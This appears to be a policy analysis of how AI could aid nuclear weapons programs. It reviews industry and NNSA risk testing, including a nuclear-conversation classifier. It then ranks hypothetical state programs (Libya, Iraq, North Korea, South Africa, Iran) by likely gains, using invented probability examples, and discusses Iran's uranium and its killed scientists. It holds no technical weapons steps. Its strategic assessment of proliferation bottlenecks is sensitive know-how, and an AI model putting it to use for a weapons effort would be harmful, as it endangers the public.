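Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main problem is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The Forum expects AI mainly to worsen existing threats, without creating entirely new ones.

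Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, reach much the same conclusion for the Vienna Center. They think AI would help a non-state group most with choosing a target and planning. To carry out the attack, the group would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk facilities. Some of the experts they consulted doubted how much the newest models add, because earlier software could also sift through large amounts of data. Case Lackner and Kara describe their paper as independent, but the Forum funded the workshops that both publications draw on, so the agreement between the publications is not independent confirmation.

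A thief has to get past guards, barriers and alarms to reach material that someone else has made, while a state usually has to make the material itself, perhaps in secret. AI that helped technicians maintain an enrichment plant would be useless to the thief but could ease the state's biggest problem. The finding that material is the bottleneck therefore leaves open whether AI would help a state program, though it would have to help with making the material.

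The workshops looked at the security of facilities instead of trying to answer that question. The Forum explains that assessing nuclear risks is difficult without extensive expertise and highly classified information, and that focusing on facilities avoids much of the difficulty. The choice was sensible for an association of private companies, but it left out the programs most likely to produce a bomb.

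Individual companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic says the risk is hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive, and it has worked with the NNSA to test its models since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, described such tests as a matter of national security.

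Anthropic and the NNSA also developed a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the system sorts conversations, not how much a model could help a weapons program. Few people who ask about nuclear physics want to build a bomb, so the classifier's alarms have the same base-rate problem as alarms from shipping records.

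Companies' published risk assessments concentrate on weapons other than nuclear ones. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers chemical and biological weapons. A review of its successor, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions the same weapons alongside misaligned AI and automated research. Herzog, Berke and colleagues note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that several companies recently restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

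According to TIME, the companies have also publicly committed to mitigating nuclear and radiological risks. They may give these risks less space in their public reports because they regard fissile material as a strong barrier, or because they cannot publish the results of government tests. A public report without a nuclear section is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

Experts who met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 want developers to evaluate their systems more broadly. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask companies to assess new capabilities before release and to consider whether they lower practical barriers to proliferation. A separate principle covers theft and sabotage.

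For state programs, such an assessment would require a long trial with experienced teams, which nobody has yet run. Developers could run one without using weapons information by giving the teams a harmless industrial problem. The results would also provide some evidence for the growth rate in Allison and Herzog's model, which is currently based on AI progress.

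## Which kinds of programs would gain most

Weapons programs differ so much in what they lack that even a good trial with experienced teams would not show which states have the most to gain from AI. Libya could not get its staff to come to work, Iraq had capable engineers in rival teams, and South Africa ran a small program well enough to finish it. The ranking also depends on what counts as a gain.

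### Three meanings of gain

The weakest programs can easily show the largest proportional improvement. If AI raised a program's chance of getting a bomb from 1% to 3%, the chance would triple, but 97 out of 100 such programs would still fail.

Slow programs that would have finished anyway tend to save the most time. If AI made half of a project's work go 1.5 times as fast, the whole project would take a sixth less time. That would save four years in a 24-year program but only one year in a six-year program.

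AI is most likely to turn failure into success in programs that already have a moderate chance of getting a bomb. Raising that chance from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5, but 20 more of every 100 such programs would succeed. Tripling a 1% chance would add only two successes per 100 programs, and a program with a 95% chance can gain at most five percentage points.

These numbers are invented, but which real state gains most can also depend on which of the three meanings is used. A government that wants to predict how many states will have nuclear weapons should look for programs that AI could turn from failures into successes. A state whose neighbor has a program that will probably succeed should care more about the time saved. The proportional improvement is a better measure of how good the AI is than of how dangerous the program has become.

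### Six programs compared

The table gives rough judgments about six kinds of program, each before it had its first weapon.

| Program | Likely binding constraint | Proportional improvement | Time saved | Chance of turning failure into success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow personalist state (Libya) | Staff and supervision | Large, from almost nothing | Unclear | Small |
| Fragmented state with real engineers (Iraq) | Cooperation between teams, then fissile material | Moderate | Months to years | Moderate, but disputed |
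| Disciplined but isolated state (North Korea) | Foreign equipment and fissile material | Moderate | Possibly years | Small, since it succeeded anyway |
| Small, well-run program (South Africa) | Fissile material | Small to moderate | Probably months | Small, since it succeeded anyway |
| Program that has lost senior scientists (Iran) | Usable uranium or experienced managers | Unclear | Months or years | Unclear |
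| Advanced industrial state without weapons | A political decision | Small | Probably months | Small |

In Libya, AI could have taught some staff and done desk work for the few who were committed, but it could not have made the others come to work or kept a plant running every day. It is unclear how much time AI would have saved, because Libya might never have finished its program.

For Iraq, AI could have helped diagnose faults and spot parts of the project that were poorly coordinated with the rest, but it could not have made rival teams share their files and people. The last entry in Iraq's row is disputed because Hymans blames bad management, which AI would not have fixed, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have succeeded without the war. AI would have made the most difference in a case between the two, where a reasonably well-run program was stuck on a few technical problems.

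Hymans also objects to the whole exercise in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that a historical what-if is plausible only if it changes very little about the past. Imagining a longer Iraqi program means imagining that Saddam did not invade Kuwait and still supported the project in 1990. Hymans doubts both. When American bombing began, the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields, which a ruler counting on them for a bomb would be unlikely to do. This is a good objection to confident claims about Iraq in the 1990s, but it matters less for comparing types of programs, since another ruler with a similar program might avoid a war.

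North Korea's program was disciplined in the sense that it lasted a very long time. Its government scored poorly on the index of state capacity that Hymans used, so it is not an example of good institutions. Its engineers had few foreign colleagues to ask, and AI could have supplied some of the advice they lacked, though not replaced imported equipment. The estimate of "possibly years" is uncertain because not all of the time was spent working. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years, and technical advice could not have shortened the freeze.

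South Africa had less to fix. AI might have let its already small staff do more, but the program would still have needed enriched uranium. The table may understate the gain, because a small program may have only one expert in each subject, so losing or lacking one does more damage than in a program of thousands.

North Korea and South Africa look like poor candidates for turning failure into success because they succeeded. A new program that resembled either of them might fail. For a new state as persistent and isolated as North Korea, the entry for turning failure into success might well be "moderate".

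An advanced industrial state already has engineers, factories and managers, and often a civilian nuclear industry. AI could save its specialists some time, but the main obstacle is that its government has decided against a bomb or fears how allies and neighbors would react. South Korea, the one state with a high index score whose project failed, stopped under American pressure in the 1970s. Hymans adds that governments have come to regard states that seek the bomb as "paranoid and power-mad", which gives most leaders a reason not to seek it.

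Allison and Herzog think AI could affect a state's decision to seek a bomb. They argue that by lowering technical barriers, AI makes a bomb cheaper to attempt, so states once deterred by the complexity may come to see one as feasible. That fits a middling state better than an advanced one, which probably never doubted that it could build a bomb. Their discussion of hedging is more relevant to advanced states. A state that hedges builds up its civilian nuclear abilities and puts off any decision about weapons. AI could make hedging more attractive by shortening the time between a decision and a weapon, although an advanced state would already expect that time to be fairly short.

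### Iran after the killings

Iran is the hardest of the six to judge because it is still losing people and outsiders cannot see what it has left. It has long said that its program is peaceful, and US intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that it was not actively pursuing a bomb.

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel set out to kill the leading scientists in Iran's nuclear program. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14 had died and that they "basically had everything in their mind", according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 dead, but the institute could link only the 11 on the Israeli military's list to Iran's suspected weapons work. One of the others was the wife of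 a scientist on the list, and another may have died because a neighboring building exploded.

The eleven were 60 years old on average. Ten had held university posts, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND, a defense research organization that many analysts see as the successor to Iran's earlier weapons program. Iran therefore lost teachers and organizers as well as specialists. Good organizers may have long been scarce. A memorandum from 2000 suggests that colleagues of one of the eleven, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, thought he had taken on too much and needed to hand some of it to a project manager.

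The killings continued after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Fox News reports the death of SPND's head, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) reports the death of SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that supreme leader Ali Khamenei died in the first hour of the war and that his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

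Analysts disagree about how much all this has delayed Iran. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually get the job done. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that Iran would replace the people but would find their experience hard to replace. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the think tank CSIS, also stresses the loss of tacit knowledge.

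Estimates of the delay in months and years are even further apart. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission thought the June 2025 strikes had set Iran back "many years", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. But Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that before the strikes, US intelligence estimated Iran would need three to six months to build a weapon, and afterwards nine months to a year. The later estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two more months of war. The same month, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Iran had suffered a major setback, according to Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*.

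Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A state can lose much of its ability to run a large program and still be able to build one weapon quickly. Reuters' sources also said that the 2026 campaign had concentrated on conventional military targets, which helps explain why the American estimate stayed the same.

If the American figures are right, the bombing and the killings together set Iran back about six months. Even an AI system that perfectly replaced every dead scientist could then recover no more than six months, and it would recover less if damaged buildings caused part of the delay. If the Israeli estimate is right and the killings caused most of the delay, replacing the scientists could save years.

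AI is unlikely to replace senior scientists perfectly. It could do some of the calculations and teach some of the students, but how much of the scientists' experience it could recover depends on what they wrote down, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Iran scaled down its earlier program in 2003, its leaders wanted to document all their past work and keep their best staff. But Israel stole much of the archive in 2018 and destroyed a copy in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that in such a secretive program only a few people knew the latest work and how it all fitted together. Without their notes, an AI system would have the same gaps as their successors.

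AI also could not remove the fear of joining a weapons project. Israel has threatened a much larger group of scientists and offered rewards to informants, so anyone who joins has to worry about colleagues as well as air raids. Lamson thinks this could affect whether successors are willing to take part. Substituting AI for some of the staff would leave fewer people to intimidate. However, a single system that held all the program's records would be an obvious target for intelligence services that have already penetrated Iran's institutions.

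The attacks may instead make scientists more willing to work on weapons. Hymans argued in 2013 that Iran's program was slow largely because its best scientists were reluctant to build a bomb for the ayatollahs, and he predicted that bombing would rally them. He cited reports that many students at top universities had switched to nuclear subjects after a young chemical engineer was killed. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) points out that Iran's parliament passed a law to expand enrichment after the program's former head, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was killed in 2020. Neither example shows that experienced scientists became keener on weapons work. If they did, Iran would have more capable people for AI to assist, and the loss of the older generation would matter less.

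The biggest unknown is Iran's uranium. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst in Geneva, told the Associated Press that "the key element is the material" and that the rest is reasonably well known. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to the IAEA. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November 19, 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites and nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium.

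If Iran can't reach the uranium or can't enrich it further, material is its binding constraint, and replacing scientists would change little. If it can do both, the constraint may be experienced people. The table therefore leaves Iran's entries open.

### If AI replaces missing skill

The argument that weak programs would gain most is that they have the most gaps for AI to fill. The customer support study found this pattern among office workers, and in Yemen, AI did programming work for a weapons workshop that apparently lacked programmers.

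Weak programs are also more likely to waste years on bad advice that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge of a secret laboratory meant to achieve controlled nuclear fusion. Four years later Richter reported success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Hymans uses the case to show that poorly managed countries often can't tell experts from frauds. An AI system could easily have raised doubts about Richter, but so could Argentina's own physicists, and Perón lost their support by backing Richter so completely.

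A larger problem for the argument is that a weapons program fails if any essential part fails. Suppose a program has to complete five jobs, and its chance of success is the product of its chances at each. A weak program has a 20% chance at every job, a mixed program has a 90% chance at three and a 20% chance at the other two, and a strong program has a 90% chance at all five. For any job that AI covers, it raises a chance below 80% to 80%.

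| Program | Without AI | AI covers two jobs | AI covers all five jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at all five | 0.03% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Good at three, weak at two | 3% | 47% | 47% |
| Good at all five | 59% | 59% | 59% |

In the middle column, AI covers the mixed program's two weak jobs and any two of the weak program's. Both programs become 16 times as likely to succeed, but the weak one still almost certainly fails, while the mixed one now has nearly an even chance. The expected number of nuclear-armed states depends on how many percentage points each program gains. By that measure, even if AI is a true substitute, the weakest programs gain most only if AI can substitute for nearly everything they lack.

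The example treats the jobs as unrelated, but in a real program bad management lowers the chances of success at every job. If AI could fix management, it would raise the chances at all five, but the evidence on dictators and their officials gives little reason to expect AI to do so.

### If AI needs skilled people around it

The opposing view is that AI mainly helps people who can already do much of the work, as Hymans believes of foreign help. If so, the weak program in the example would get less from AI than the table shows, perhaps nothing, because nobody there could check or carry out its advice. The mixed program would still get most of the benefit, because a team with good machinists and physicists but no programmer can test the software that AI writes. AI then both replaces the missing programmer and complements the rest of the team, so the two views are less opposed than they sound.

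The strong program gains nothing in the example only because AI never raises its 90% chance of success at each job. If AI also made good staff more reliable and raised each chance to 95%, the program's overall chance would rise from 59% to 77%. That 18-point gain is larger than the weak program's gain from help with two jobs, but well below the mixed program's 44 points.

The evidence, including the biology trials, suggests that AI complements existing skill in physical work rather than replacing it. The evidence on desk work is more divided. Nuclear programs need both kinds of work, but the physical work, especially producing fissile material, usually determines how long they take. For now, then, AI is most likely to turn failure into success in states that have working equipment, trained crews and reasonably honest reporting but lack a few specialists. Iraq may have been close to this position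 by 1990. Iran may be in it today, if it can reach its uranium and younger staff can run what is left of the program.

### Leaders who stay committed

A capable program gains little from AI if its leader loses interest. Suppose AI would raise a program's chance of success from 40% to 60%, but there is only a 50% chance that the leader will support it long enough. The gain is then 10 percentage points, compared with 20 if the leader were certain to persist. A somewhat less capable program could therefore gain more under a more determined leader.

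Neither Gaddafi nor Saddam ever made nuclear weapons his main priority, and Good Authority reports that both had to choose between projects when oil money ran short. Braut-Hegghammer warns there that other personalist leaders could be more determined. Judging every such regime by Iraq and Libya could therefore understate the danger.

AI could also affect a leader's commitment. If he tends to lose interest when results are poor, as Hymans believes, early progress with AI might keep him funding the program, while an honest forecast might discourage him. In Iran, the new supreme leader's intentions may matter more than these effects. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raised the question of his intentions in September, three months after Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war.

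### Robots and more capable agents

Today's AI leaves most physical work to people. If robots could do that work, and AI agents could run a long project with little supervision, the case that weak states would gain most would be much stronger. Robots do not take second jobs or go on strike, and they could report their work directly, without a frightened manager rewriting the report. In the example, this would be like moving from the middle column to the last, where the weak program's chance rises to 33%. Automation would also suit a personalist ruler, because it might let him have the project without the large professional class that usually comes with it.

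States with a strong industrial base would probably benefit first, because somebody has to install the robots and keep them working, as at the automated laboratory in Shanghai. Libya never even unpacked many of its centrifuge parts. Weak states would probably benefit only after suppliers had made the equipment easy to install and maintain, and export controls might keep some of it from reaching them at all. A ruler with only a few engineers who understood the machines would also depend on those few even more, and would find it harder to punish them.

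More capable agents without robots would instead favor states with plenty of technicians and few senior specialists. The agents could take over much of the planning, software and analysis, and leave people to do the building. Iran may have become such a state. Agents would have done little for Libya, which was short of both technicians and specialists.

### What would change these judgments

If a state seems unable to use the nuclear equipment it buys, the best evidence that this is changing would be equipment in regular use and staff who stay for years. A larger budget or another shipment would be much weaker evidence, since Libya had both and still lacked that ability. If the state began to run complicated civilian plants with its own people, it would look more like Iraq, and its staff could make more use of AI.

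A fragmented program would look more dangerous if its managers reported failures and kept their jobs, or if it closed a failing project and moved the staff elsewhere. Outsiders can sometimes learn of this from defectors or intercepted messages, though often too late. Frequent changes of leadership and duplicate projects would make the program look less dangerous. Analysts could watch whether an isolated state still has to import the same parts. If it does, AI has not relieved its main shortage.

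An inspection in Iran could reveal more about what limits its nuclear program than any study of AI. If inspectors found the uranium destroyed or out of reach, material would be the constraint. If they found that Iran could recover it and had working centrifuges elsewhere, the loss of experienced people would matter much more, and so would anything that could replace them. Several former Israeli security officials believe that Iran has kept the uranium, advanced centrifuges and expertise it needs to rebuild, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to check whether they are right.

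An advanced industrial state would move up the list mainly for political reasons, such as the loss of an ally's protection or a decision to restrict inspections. A better AI model alone would not move it up, because such states will have good models whether or not they want a bomb.

Evidence about AI itself could come from ordinary industry. If badly run companies started to operate chemical plants or power stations reliably with AI and far fewer trained staff, the low rating for states like Libya might no longer hold. If AI mostly helped plants that already ran well, states that have trained crews but lack a few specialists would remain the bigger concern.
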